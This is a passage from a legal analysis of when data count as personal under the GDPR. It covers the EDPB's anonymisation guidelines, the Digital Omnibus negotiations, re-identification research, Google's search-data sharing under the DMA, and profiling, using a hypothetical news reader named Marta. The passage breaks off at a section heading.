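Depending on the circumstances, the parties the EDPB considers can include rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, as the Court did in *Breyer*, but evidence of a concrete risk can rebut that assumption. In another example, a media company wants to give a public authority data that only the company's own files could decode. The authority will not break into those files, but criminals might, because the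 company's network security is out of date and media companies have had several break-ins. If the criminals could also intercept the shared data, it would not be anonymous for them, so the company decides to improve its security before testing the data again.

As that example shows, the relative approach starts to resemble the absolute approach if a company has to consider everyone who might steal the data. The two still differ because a party with no realistic access to the data does not count, and good security makes access by outsiders unlikely. An organisation that protects a file well and does not share it may have only a few parties to consider.

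A typical data licence forbids the buyer to re-identify anyone. The EDPB says such a ban can support technical measures but is not a prohibition by law, even if it binds both parties, though a seller may treat it as the kind of legal prohibition the Court described in *Breyer*. The parties can change the contract, or one of them may ignore it. The EDPB's position seems right for advertising data, where a seller who has already been paid has little reason to check what the buyer does. It is harsher on a hospital that audits its research partners and would sue them over a breach, although the EDPB leaves some room for such arrangements by considering whether a measure is reliable, verifiable and enforceable. A statute can do more than a contract. The GDPR has no specific ban on re-identification, but in 2018 the United Kingdom made it a criminal offence to re-identify people knowingly or recklessly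 without the consent of the controller that removed their identities.

The EDPB also says that when a company processes data on a client's behalf, the data is personal if the client can identify the people in it. A shop that sends customer records to an agency for analysis can identify its customers, so the agency is processing personal data even if it could not name one of them. If a research institute receives coded patient records from a hospital and decides for itself how to use them, the test is whether the institute can identify the patients with the means available to it. The board derives the rule for processors from the GDPR's purpose of stopping controllers from escaping their duties by outsourcing the work. It cites no judgment in support, so a court could take a different view. But without the rule, a cloud company storing encrypted logs might argue that it had no security duties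 under the GDPR because it could not read them.

Data can also change status over time. A leak may give a recipient the information it was missing, or a new technique may make identification easier. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost further, especially by gathering scattered public information. It recommends periodic checks and a safety margin. Organisations that find this too complicated can use the board's "simplified approach" and disregard the differences between recipients. This amounts to applying the absolute approach as an optional precaution. Data that fail the simplified test are not necessarily personal in law, and the board warns that outsiders cannot use the test to prove that they are.

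### Marta's data in five places

Suppose Marta has an account with the news site, which has her name, email address and reading history. These are personal data for the site under any interpretation. If the site passes the history on, it is disclosing personal data and needs a legal basis, whether or not the recipient can identify her. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the site must also tell her about the recipients when it collects the data, including any that will never be able to identify her. The GDPR lets the site list categories of recipients in that notice instead of naming each one.

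A company that targets people by pseudonym may gain nothing from the relative approach, even after *EDPS v SRB*. The ad exchange has a log under u-48213 and no name. Like Deloitte in that case, it does not know who is behind the code, though someone else does. But Deloitte needed the comments for a valuation, and nothing it did with a code affected the person who wrote the comment. The exchange uses its code to recognise one browser and help bidders decide what the person using it will see. Under the EDPB's definition, it has then already identified Marta. It does not matter how little else the exchange could find out, because the EDPB applies the test of likely means only to people who are not yet identified.

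The argument assumes that singling someone out counts as identifying them, which the CJEU has not squarely held. If the Court required a name or some other link to civil identity, the exchange could argue that it does not know who the people are, but it would then have to be careful about its customers.

One of those customers is a data broker, a company that compiles and sells information about people. Suppose the news site attaches a hash of Marta's email address to its bid requests, and the exchange sells the resulting log to the broker. A hash is a fixed-length string computed from an input. The same address always gives the same string, but there is no practical way to calculate the address from the string alone. The broker already has a marketing list with Marta's name and email address, so it can identify her by hashing every address on the list and looking for a match. The log is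 therefore personal data for the broker. Under *Scania*, it is also personal data for the exchange that supplied it, even if the exchange could not have found her name itself.

Hashing protects phone numbers even less. Portuguese mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 9, which leaves at most 100 million possibilities. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds, without any marketing list. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a long secret value. Anyone without the secret would have to guess it too, which is not feasible if it was chosen at random.

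Suppose a research firm wants to publish how many different people saw each advertising campaign. The exchange sends it a list of adverts, with the day each was shown and a keyed hash of the cookie ID, and keeps the key. The firm decides what to study. It has no other data under the same hashes and no way of sending anything to anyone's browser. It can tell that the bicycle advert was shown four times under one hash, but it cannot act on that. If its security is good and it doesn't pass the list on, the data are probably anonymous for the firm. It would then need no legal basis under the GDPR and would not have to answer an access request from Marta. The exchange would still need a legal basis and would still have to answer her request.

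If the exchange had hired the same firm to prepare the figures on its behalf, the firm would be a processor. The list would then be personal data in the firm's hands because the exchange can identify people, even though the data and the security would be the same.

The hardest case is a lab that buys a year of click logs from the exchange to train a recommendation model. The exchange has replaced each cookie ID with a random number, so each user's clicks stay linked, and the contract forbids the lab to identify anyone. The lab is closer to the research firm than to the exchange, because it has no adverts to place and is interested only in general patterns. But a year of clicks is far more revealing than a list of adverts, some page addresses contain usernames, and a large lab may have other datasets to compare the log with. The contract alone does not offset these risks. Whether the log is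 personal data for the lab therefore depends on what a serious attempt at identification would find, not on whether the seller calls the file "anonymised".

Even if the attempt finds nothing and the log is anonymous for the lab, it can become personal data again when the lab passes it on. If the lab sends a sample to the news site to compare models, the site can match the times of the clicks with its own records and find Marta's account. The sample is then personal data for the site and for the transfer, and indirectly for the lab. Posting the log online would be riskier, since *OC v Commission* requires the lab to consider what any likely reader could do, including a skilled journalist.

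It is less clear whether the possibility of such a transfer is enough to change the lab's position. The Court wrote about making data available and transferring it. The EDPB goes further in its draft and considers it enough that the lab is reasonably likely to be able to pass the data on and that nobody can rule out that the recipient has the means to identify people. Because almost any company can send a file to someone, the draft, read literally, would make it hard for a lab to treat a purchased log as anonymous without firm limits on where the log can go. The final version should explain whether this affects a company that has no plans to share the data and has measures to prevent sharing.

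### The Commission's proposed definition

In the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed to write the relative approach into Article 4(1). Information would be personal data for an organisation only if that organisation can identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because another one, such as a potential later recipient, can identify the person. A separate Article 41a would have let the Commission adopt rules on when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations.

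The Commission presented the change as taking account of *EDPS v SRB*, according to *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists. A draft of recital 27 in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a March 2026 file of German comments, gives this some support. It follows the Court in explaining that pseudonymised data need not be personal "in all cases and for every person or entity".

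Supporters have a good case. A small company currently has to read four judgments and a long draft guideline to find out whether it is subject to the GDPR, and a sentence in the definition would be easier to find and apply. Good pseudonymisation costs money, and fewer companies will pay for it if recipients have the same duties with or without it. A recipient that cannot identify Marta would also struggle to give her access to her data without first collecting more information about her. She can still turn to the original controller, which remains responsible.

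The provision on later recipients also addresses a real difficulty. Under the EDPB's draft, a company's duties may depend on what others could do with data they do not yet have. The Commission's text would let the company consider only its own means of identifying people.

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion of February 2026, arguing that it went well beyond the Court's case law and was far more than a technical adjustment. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The two bodies also objected to Article 41a because it would let the Commission decide by implementing act how far the GDPR reaches.

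The first two parts of the proposed addition are fairly close to *EDPS v SRB*, but the part about later recipients is much harder to reconcile with the Court's case law. In *Scania*, vehicle numbers could indirectly be personal data for the manufacturer because of the means available to the dealers, and the Court confirmed this reasoning in 2025. The proposal does not state an exception for actual transfers, and a company selling a log to a broker would surely rely on that omission. Because the Commission wrote only about a *potential* recipient, a defender could argue that the recipient's means would still count in an actual transfer.

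The wording has another weakness for advertising, because it depends on whether an organisation can "identify" the person but does not define "identify". A bidder that knows Marta only as k-907 would argue that it cannot identify her and that its targeting records are therefore outside the GDPR. The EDPB would answer that the bidder identifies her every time it chooses an advert for her browser. If the bidder won, the records of any other company in the chain that worked only with codes would also be outside the GDPR. The assurance that Marta can always turn to the original controller would then be weaker, because the exchange that collected the data would make the same argument. The supporters' case is therefore stronger for the research firm than for the bidder. A definition that exempted the research firm's data but clearly kept the bidder's under the GDPR would have met much of the criticism.

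### The Council's alternative

The member states rejected the change early on. A compromise text dated 20 February 2026 removed the new definition, according to the IAPP. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reported that the text also deleted Article 41a, and described the two deletions as burying the Commission's attempt to reopen the GDPR. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed both deletions.

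A separate article later covered pseudonymised data again, without changing the definition. According to the cover note to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Council presidency added a paragraph on 22 June about passing pseudonymised data to a third party who has, or can obtain, the means to identify people. That is the situation in *Scania*, which the Commission had tried to limit with its wording. The provision was Article 29a in the June draft, but later reports call it Article 25a.

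According to Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, the compromise by September provided that pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. This was much of what the Commission had wanted, but in a narrower provision. The negotiating position that member states agreed on 21 October keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an article on pseudonymisation. White emphasises the unchanged definition, while Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the result as a relative definition backed by the new article. The two descriptions are compatible because the existing definition is already relative under *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB*.

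Some governments and business groups think too little is left of the reform as a whole. In written comments in June, collected in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark objected to none of the changes individually but saw "not much simplification left" when they were taken together. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary from supporters of deregulation, argues that new wording would probably achieve little because the authorities that turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" would read any new exemption narrowly.

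In Marta's case, the Council's approach would mainly help organisations such as the research firm, which could rely on an article of the GDPR instead of a court judgment about a failed bank. It would help the exchange and the bidder less, because a rule for organisations "unable to identify" people still depends on what counts as identifying them. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the Omnibus, according to Rijo, and the Commission's definition could still return in the negotiations.

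## Whether behaviour alone is enough to recognise someone

Suppose the lab that buys a year of click logs asks the exchange for a safer file. The exchange removes IP addresses, deletes usernames from page addresses and destroys the list connecting its random numbers to cookie IDs. The file still keeps each person's clicks together, with their times and the type of device, because the lab needs sequences to train a recommendation model. Whether anyone can recognise Marta from her clicks depends on how unusual her habits are and whether they are also recorded somewhere else.

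### How much information it takes

Computer scientists measure this kind of information in bits. Each bit halves the number of people who fit a description, so a fact that is true of one person in 50 provides log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Picking out one of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants takes log₂ 450,000,000, or about 28.7 bits.

A device fingerprint that carries 18 bits of identifying information divides the EU population by 2^18, or 262,144, which leaves about 1,700 people who could be Marta. Suppose a company also knows four sites that she visits, each visited by one person in 50. If the visits are independent, one person in 50^4, or 6.25 million, visits all four. The four sites alone would leave 72 people in the EU. But among the 1,700 people with Marta's fingerprint, the expected number of others who visit all four is about 0.0003, so the combination almost certainly fits nobody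 else.

Visits are rarely independent, though. Marta's four sites might be a cycling magazine, a race calendar, a forum and a bicycle shop. If one person in 50 reads the magazine and one in five of its readers visits each of the others, the share who visit all four is 1/50 × (1/5)^3, or one in 6,250. Adding the fingerprint leaves an average of 0.27 other people who match, so there is about a one in four chance that someone else matches.

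Country and language can distort the sum far more. About one EU resident in 42 lives in Portugal. If nearly everyone in Portugal used the same four sites and nobody elsewhere did, each site would seem to provide more than five bits. Yet all four together would reveal only that Marta is one of more than ten million people living in Portugal. Her fingerprint overlaps with her browsing in the same way, since it includes her browser's language and time zone, which also point to Portugal.

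The 18 bits are also an average. An old laptop with unusual fonts may have a unique fingerprint, while many thousands of new phones with standard settings may share the same one. The arithmetic shows that very little data can be enough to recognise someone, but finding out how often this works requires real records.

### What the studies found

The 18-bit figure comes from Peter Eckersley's *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), a study for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. Eckersley collected fingerprints from about 470,000 browsers that visited a test site, and 83.6% were unique in the sample. Visitors to such a site probably care about privacy and may have unusual settings. In 2018, Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry collected over two million fingerprints from a popular French website with a general audience, and only 33.6% were unique. Browsers have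 changed since both studies, so neither figure describes today's devices.

Olejnik, Castelluccia and Janc (2012) applied the same idea to browsing histories. At the time, a web page could test whether a visitor had opened particular links, a weakness that browser makers have since largely fixed. The researchers' test site used this weakness to collect 368,284 partial histories, of which 69% were unique. Among people for whom the test found at least four visited sites, 97% had a unique history. Checking only 50 well-chosen sites produced a unique pattern for 42% of visitors.

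Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020) repeated the work at Mozilla with two weeks of data from about 52,000 Firefox users. They found 48,919 distinct histories, 99% of which belonged to only one user. In a harder test, they tried to match each person's browsing in one week with their browsing in the other. This worked for about half of the people who visited at least 50 different domains, and for over 80% of those who visited 150 or more. A history can therefore be unique in a dataset but change too much from week to week to identify the person.

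The result also depends on the number of candidates. Picking one history out of 49,000 takes less than 16 bits of information, against 28.7 for the whole EU, so the success rate would fall if the candidates were all Europeans. But a company seldom has to start with all Europeans, because a device type or an IP address that reveals the city reduces the number of candidates before anyone compares histories.

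Film ratings can identify people as well as browsing records can. Netflix published about 100 million ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, without their names, for a 2006 competition to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) calculated that someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their dates to within two weeks could identify the subscriber's record in 99% of cases, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough in 68% of cases. They then compared the Netflix data with a few dozen public profiles on the film site IMDb and found two subscribers whose ratings matched so closely that coincidence was very unlikely. The EDPB cites this study in its July 2026 draft, which warns that it is hard to know whether inaccuracies in data are large enough to prevent a match.

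Companies sometimes change the pseudonyms they assign to people at intervals so that nobody can follow a person for long. Crețu and colleagues (2022) tested whether behaviour can still link a person's records after such a change. They trained a neural network on phone records of more than 40,000 people, using only the pattern of who contacted whom and when. It recognised 52% of them in a later period from their own contacts and their contacts' contacts, and still recognised 24% after 20 weeks. If the exchange gave Marta a new random number every month, a lab might be able to link her records from different months, though clicks on articles may be less stable than friendships.

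Recent studies have used language models to identify people from text they write. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could match pseudonymous accounts with other profiles of the same person. In their best result, the models found 68% of the matches, and about nine in ten of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that accuracy. Tianshi Li (2026) used commercially available AI agents with web search to try to identify people in interviews that Anthropic had published without names. The agents linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, which in some cases identified the interviewee.

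People who write about themselves mention their work, their town and their opinions, but a bare click log contains much less of this. The two studies are therefore better evidence about comments, search queries and chatbot conversations than about Marta's cycling articles. They matter for click logs mainly because they reduce the effort needed to try to identify someone. The EDPB notes that most documented re-identification techniques already run on ordinary hardware, so time and cost generally don't prevent their use. The harder part has been finding other information to compare the data with, and the board expects AI agents to make that easier too.

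### Unique records and people within reach

Suppose Marta is the only person in the lab's file who reads about cycling, opera and Finnish grammar, usually before seven in the morning. Her record is unique but, like the unique row in the news site's file of reading totals, it does not yet give anyone a way to reach her.

The lab then buys a second log, from an online bookshop, and finds someone who reads about the same three subjects at the same hours. It can now link the two records and knows more about the person behind them. If the bookshop's log also labels her only with a random number, the lab still can't reach her. But if that log contains an advertising ID that is still in use, the lab or one of its customers can send adverts to her phone, which means she is identified in the EDPB's sense.

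A company that sees behaviour as it happens may not need a second log. If Marta deletes her cookies, the exchange could notice after a few days that a "new" browser opens the same pages at the same hours as u-48213, and go back to showing it bicycle adverts. This would be slower than using a cookie and sometimes wrong, but the exchange could act on a match immediately.

A description can fit exactly one record by chance. In a file of 365 people, "born on 3 May" has about a 37% chance of fitting exactly one person if birthdays are spread evenly, and anyone can make up that description without opening the file. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim used this kind of example in 2020 to argue that isolating a row shows a weakness in the data only if the description would be very unlikely to fit exactly one person by luck. In *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation*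 (2021), Altman, Cohen and colleagues likewise found a tension between a common theory of singling out and its mathematical analysis, and proposed that lawyers and computer scientists evaluate anonymisation methods together.

### The EDPB's three criteria

The EDPB's draft turns these distinctions into a procedure with three criteria. Data that meet all three count as anonymous. If the data fail one, the organisation has to investigate further before it can decide whether they are anonymous.

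**No Record Isolation** requires that the data contain no unique combination of values that relates to one person. According to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, it was previously called "No Singling Out". The new name is more accurate because a unique record is only a step towards singling someone out. A "record" here means everything in the data that is known to relate to the same person, so Marta's record in the lab's file is her entire year of clicks. Longer records are more likely to be unique.

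The **no linkage** condition, as Stephenson Harwood summarise it, requires that nobody can connect a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. PPC Land (2026) describes the draft's example of a shop that sells board games and removes the direct identifiers from its purchase records. Customers also list the games they own on a public website. If the combinations of games match, the shop's file fails the condition, much as the Netflix file did.

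"No inference" requires that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights and interests, and if it depends on the data and could not have come from general knowledge or facts about the general population.

The EDPB suggests that an organisation test whether a conclusion depends on one person's data by preparing its file twice, once from all the original records and once without that person's, and comparing what the two versions reveal. Suppose the news site publishes the finding that cyclists often click on bicycle adverts. Removing Marta's records hardly changes this finding, so a guess that she would click comes from knowledge about cyclists in general. But if the site publishes that one reader in her small parish reads about Finnish grammar,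 removing her records reduces the count to zero. A neighbour who knows that Marta is learning Finnish could infer from the figure that she reads the site.

Aggregate figures can also fail this criterion. In one of the draft's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, who form a team, earn €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

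An attack must also produce usable information. In another example, someone tries to infer the salaries in a large organisation and gets one right but cannot tell which one, so the criterion is not violated. A technique that reliably identifies even one person does violate it, because the file is anonymous only if everyone in it is sufficiently protected.

#### When a criterion fails

The next step depends on which criterion the data fail. If a record is unique, the organisation has to check whether anyone could use it, alone or with linked data, to single out the person. According to PPC Land, the draft gives the example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but the survey can still be anonymous because nothing in the answers identifies the person who gave them.

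That example may become outdated, because language models have recently re-identified people from free text, and someone who answers thirty questions may mention a job, a town or a child's school. A cinema would have to read the answers, or test them with the tools an outsider might use, before relying on the example.

If someone can link the data to another dataset, the EDPB tells the organisation to test the combined information against the three criteria again. A match that adds only a year of birth and part of a postcode may still leave many candidates, but an email address is enough to identify the person. Failing the No Inference criterion is a clearer sign that someone is identifiable, because a conclusion counts as specific only if it already concerns an identifiable person. Even then, drawing the conclusion may require information that only some organisations can get, so whether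 the person is identifiable can differ between organisations.

The EDPB applies the inference criterion to behaviour in Example 15. A company receives precise location data from the users of an app, deletes the direct identifiers and arranges the data into a 24-hour track for each user. Every weekday, one user is in the same residential building from eight in the evening until eight in the morning, and in the same commercial building from nine to five. Anyone looking at the track can infer where this person lives and works, and could add both addresses to the record. The EDPB considers that inference specific and meaningful, so the tracks fail the criterion.

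A residential building may house hundreds of people, but few of them work in the same place, so home and workplace together identify this user more precisely than either address alone. Golle and Partridge (2009) calculated from census data that a typical American worker shared their combination of home and work census blocks with nobody else. A census block is often a single city block. Browsing can reveal a similar combination without location data, for example when someone opens a parish newsletter in the evening and a company's staff login page every morning.

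The lab's file would probably fail all three criteria. A year of clicks is almost certainly unique. The board thinks data are likely to meet No Linkage when nobody has recorded the same or similar information elsewhere, as with the answers to an opinion poll. Marta's file is easy to link because the news site, the exchange and several bidders may all have logged the same page view. The page addresses may also reveal her employer, illness or neighbourhood. Whether the file is personal data for the lab then depends on who could realistically get hold of both the file and the other logs.

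The lab can improve its chances by asking for less detailed data. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB says attacks work best on individual records with many precise details. The exchange could replace page addresses with broad subjects and exact times with weeks, and split the year's data into unconnected days. Each change removes bits of identifying information, but also some of what a recommendation model would learn. McCann FitzGerald think the framework leaves considerable room for dispute about when such measures are enough.

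Rock Consultancy's *Italian Regulator Fines IQVIA €7 Million* (2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority fined IQVIA Solutions Italy, a health data company, €7 million on 23 September 2026 for unlawfully processing patients' data. According to the consultancy, the case shows that removing patients' names does not make data anonymous if someone can still single out the patients.

### Interest cohorts

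Another way to protect Marta would be to show bidders only a group she belongs to. This applies k-anonymity, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining k-anonymity* as hiding each person in a group of at least k people. If k is 2,000, anyone who sees only the group is left with at least 2,000 people who could be Marta.

Google tested Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC) in Chrome in 2021. Each week the browser used the sites a person had visited to assign them a cohort number, which it gave to any participating site that requested it. The trial had 33,872 cohorts, each with at least 2,000 people. Google left the EU out of the trial and dropped FLoC in January 2022.

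If the EU's population were spread evenly over that many cohorts, each would have contained about 13,000 people, so a cohort number alone would not single anyone out. But it provides about 15 bits of identifying information. If cohort and fingerprint are independent, the expected number of other people in Marta's cohort among the 1,700 who share her 18-bit fingerprint is 0.05. A site could also store the cohort number each week to build up a sequence. Berke and Calacci (2022) simulated this with browsing data from more than 90,000 American devices and estimated that the sequence was unique for over half of them after three weeks and over 95% after four.

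The legal answer therefore depends on what a company does with the cohort number. A shop that shows one advert to everyone in cohort 14,159 and stores nothing has not distinguished Marta from the other members. If the shop saves the number in her customer account, the number becomes part of her personal data. If a tracker uses the weekly sequence of cohort numbers to recognise her browser, that sequence becomes a new identifier, and the size of each cohort no longer protects her.

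Belonging to a large group can still reveal something about a person. If nearly everyone in a cohort had visited a debt advice site, anyone who knew Marta was in it could infer that she probably had too. The EDPB warns that this can happen when most of the records that might match someone share the same value, even if nobody can tell which record is theirs.

Topics, which replaced FLoC, revealed less. Each week Chrome picked a person's five main interests from a list of several hundred, such as "cycling". A site that asked could receive one interest for each of the last three weeks, and about one in twenty of these was random. Different sites often received different interests, which made it harder to match a person across sites. Beugin and McDaniel (2024) tested Topics on the browsing histories of 1,207 people and could re-identify 2% of them across websites after one observation and 4%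 after three. The rate would be lower among millions of people, though a tracker could still combine the interests with a fingerprint.

Chrome began offering Topics to sites in 2023. Google decided in 2025 to keep third-party cookies in Chrome, and in October of that year it announced that it would retire Topics and most of the related advertising technologies. Cohorts therefore never replaced individual tracking on the web, and no EU court ruled on whether a cohort number is personal data.

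### Google's search and click data

The most direct test of the EDPB's approach so far is a dispute over search logs. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on the largest online platforms, requires Google to give rival search engines access to data on what people search for, which results they see and which they click, so that rivals can improve their own results. The article also requires that any personal data in these records be anonymised.

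Search logs can identify people even when their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days, New York Times reporters traced one of the numbers to a woman in Georgia through her searches for people with her surname and for services in her town.

In April 2026 the European Commission published draft measures specifying what Google must share and how to anonymise it. In a letter of 5 May, the EDPB called the click data "highly unique", asked whether rivals could train AI models on them and suggested adding noise, meaning small random changes (Talus, 2026). The letter became public only in September, according to *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026). The Commission's final decision, adopted on 16 July, deletes timestamps and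 limits device types to three, as the EDPB had asked. Accounts of the decision published by September did not mention noise in the click data.

Both changes remove a lot of information. Knowing which of three device types someone used gives at most 1.6 bits of information, compared with 18 for a full fingerprint. Removing the times makes it much harder to match Google's log with the log of a website that received the click. But neither change does much to protect someone who makes a rare query. If one person searches for the opening hours of a tiny repair shop in Marta's street, the shop's website may have had only one visitor from Google that week, so the two records could be matched even without the times.

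The Brussels lawyer Peter Craddock argues that the letter conflicts with the stricter anonymisation guidelines the board adopted two months later. Rijo reports that Craddock reduces the dispute to whose data Google must anonymise and which measures are enough.

The board wrote that only the person who searches needs to become anonymous. On this reading, if Marta searches for "Ana Ferreira cycling accident", Google has to prevent rivals from identifying Marta, but Ana's name can stay. The board relied on recital 61 of the DMA, which mentions the personal data of end users. Craddock calls this reading questionable and accuses the board of adding words to Article 6(11). His textual argument is stronger, since the article covers any search data that are personal and contains no exception for people named in a query.

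The letter doesn't necessarily contradict the guidelines, because the board didn't describe Google's log as anonymous for everyone in it. Talus wrote that the GDPR remains fully applicable to personal data about people such as Ana, with Google and each rival responsible as separate controllers. A rival that receives the log therefore still has to treat it as containing personal data unless it can separate those parts. The board's reading also has a practical basis, since a search log without any names would be of little use for improving searches about people. But the result is awkward when people search for themselves. If Marta looks up her own name, she is both the searcher whom Google must make anonymous and the person whose name may stay in the query, and nobody can tell from the query that the two are the same.

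The two documents agree more closely on which measures are enough than Craddock's criticism suggests. In both, the board accepts contracts only as a supplement to technical measures and cites the same paragraph of its joint guidance with the Commission. The letter adds that the contracts in this case carry more weight because a binding Commission decision requires them and provides for checks on whether rivals comply.

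That is a real difference from an ordinary data licence, but a limited one, because the decision binds Google, while rivals promise only by contract not to identify anyone. If the click data remain highly unique after the technical changes, much depends on whether anyone checks what the rivals do. In the blog post *Context Is Not a Loophole*, digidata defends the relative approach but fears that the Commission's plan could become "contractual theatre". The risk is greatest when a recipient has other data to compare. The Commission's draft also included AI chatbots with search functions among the possible recipients, and Talus warned that this could affect the uses of the data and the likely means of re-identification.

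The board described its comments as "highly contextual" and warned that the same measures might not make data anonymous elsewhere. So an exchange that sells click logs to a lab could not rely on the letter just because it had copied Google's contract terms. No public authority would have ordered those terms or be monitoring them, and the exchange would still have to show that the chance of recognising someone like Marta from the altered data is insignificant.

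## Whether predictions and audience segments are personal data

Recognising Marta's browser is useful to the bidder because a model can then use her clicks to make guesses about her, such as "likely pregnant" or "will pay more". Even if k-907 identifies her, Article 4(1) also requires that the information relate to her. A guess raises doubts about this that a record of her clicks does not, because the guess may be wrong, she never supplied it, and the model learned to make it mostly from other people's behaviour.

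### What "relating to" means

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam in 2009 and asked for a copy of his marked script. The accountants' institute refused because it did not consider the script personal data, and the Irish data protection authority agreed. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data.

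The words "any information" in the definition cover opinions and assessments as well as facts. Such information relates to a person if it has a link to them through one of the following:

- its content, because it describes the person, as Nowak's answers showed what he knew and how he reasoned;
- its purpose, because someone uses it to evaluate or influence the person, as the institute did in judging whether he was fit for the profession;
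- its effect, because using it is likely to affect the person's rights or interests, as a fail reduced his chances of becoming an accountant.

Because one link is enough, information about a thing can also relate to a person. The EDPB gives the example of a car's service record, which relates to the mechanic if someone could use it to check the mechanic's productivity. Even if a taxi firm tracks its cars only to plan better routes, the locations relate to the drivers if they show when each driver takes a break and the firm could treat a driver differently as a result.

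A guess about Marta easily meets this test. "Likely pregnant" describes her, the bidder keeps it to choose her adverts, and "will pay more" may change the price she sees. Someone else's opinion of her still counts, as the examiner's comments on Nowak did. Those comments also related to the examiner, because the same information can be personal data about several people. But the exam questions were not Nowak's personal data.

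### What counts as profiling

Producing such guesses is usually profiling. Article 4(4), which the ICO's *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling* quotes in full, defines profiling as any automated processing of personal data that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". The main examples are analysing or predicting someone's work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. Privacy International's *Data Is Power* describes profiling more loosely, as automated processing of data "personal and not". The GDPR definition covers only personal data, but a company can hardly evaluate Marta without using some personal data about her.

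When the exchange logs a page view under u-48213, it processes personal data, but collecting data is not yet profiling because it doesn't evaluate anyone. The bidder starts profiling when it calculates how likely Marta is to click.

Sorting people into groups is not always profiling either. In guidelines revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party gave the example of a business that sorts its customers by age or gender to get an overview, without making predictions about any of them. The news site is only producing a statistic when it counts its subscribers over 50, but it is profiling Marta if it puts her in a segment called "young urban parents" and picks her articles accordingly. A group statistic can still relate to an individual, as in the EDPB's example of the sixth engineer's salary.

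An automated decision is a separate step from profiling. A bank can profile a loan applicant by computer without making an automated decision, if an employee reads the profile and decides personally. A speed camera system that issues fines makes automated decisions, usually without profiling anyone. Article 22 restricts only automated decisions with serious effects. Other profiling needs only a legal basis, like any other processing.

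### Input, rule and output

A prediction has an input, a rule that the company applies to it, and an output. People who argue over whether "the segment" or "the algorithm" is personal data are often talking about different parts of the prediction.

| Case | Input | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score stored under k-907 | Personal data about Marta | Usually not personal data | Personal data about Marta |
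| A lookalike audience | Personal data about the original customers and about the strangers compared with them | Usually not personal data | Personal data about each stranger selected |
| A loan rule applied to a newcomer | The newcomer's details are personal data; the anonymised loan history is not | Not personal data | Personal data about the newcomer |

Nowak's exam is a rough guide to how the stored score should be treated. Marta's clicks correspond to his answers, the score to the examiner's comments, and the rule to the exam questions. The comparison is imperfect because the bidder's weights are derived from people's clicks, while exam questions are not derived from earlier candidates' answers. A model that has memorised some of those clicks may contain personal data, which is why the table includes the word "usually". The GDPR still applies to the score if the bidder discards it as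 soon as the auction ends, because calculating it was already processing. But if Marta later asks for a copy, the bidder may have nothing left to show her.

#### A lookalike audience

A lookalike audience consists of people whom an advertising platform selects because they resemble an advertiser's existing customers. Suppose the bicycle shop uploads the hashed email addresses of 2,000 customers to a social network. The network finds accounts for 1,400 of them and trains a model to tell these accounts apart from others. It then uses the model to score its eight million users in Portugal and puts the top 1% in the audience. These 80,000 people include Rui, who has never heard of the shop.

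Rui's place in the audience is personal data for the network, which uses it to show him an advert that his neighbour doesn't get. To find him, the network also had to profile the 7.92 million users it left out. Even if the shop's customers agreed to the upload, their consent doesn't cover Rui's data, so the network needs a legal basis for using his data too.

The shop may see only the number 80,000, which identifies nobody, but it could still share responsibility for the targeting. The CJEU held in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) that the operator of a Facebook page can be a joint controller with Facebook for visitor statistics, even if it receives them only in anonymous form. The shop seems at least as involved in the decisions as the page operator was, because it chose which customers the network would match.

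Privacy International's *We should know all our data and profiles* objects that group profiling often escapes the safeguards of data protection law. This is a fair complaint about general findings, because if a network tells a shop that its customers tend to live near the river, no individual customer can demand a copy or a correction. The complaint applies less to lookalike audiences, because a platform can show them adverts only by selecting individual accounts.

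#### A rule applied to someone outside the data

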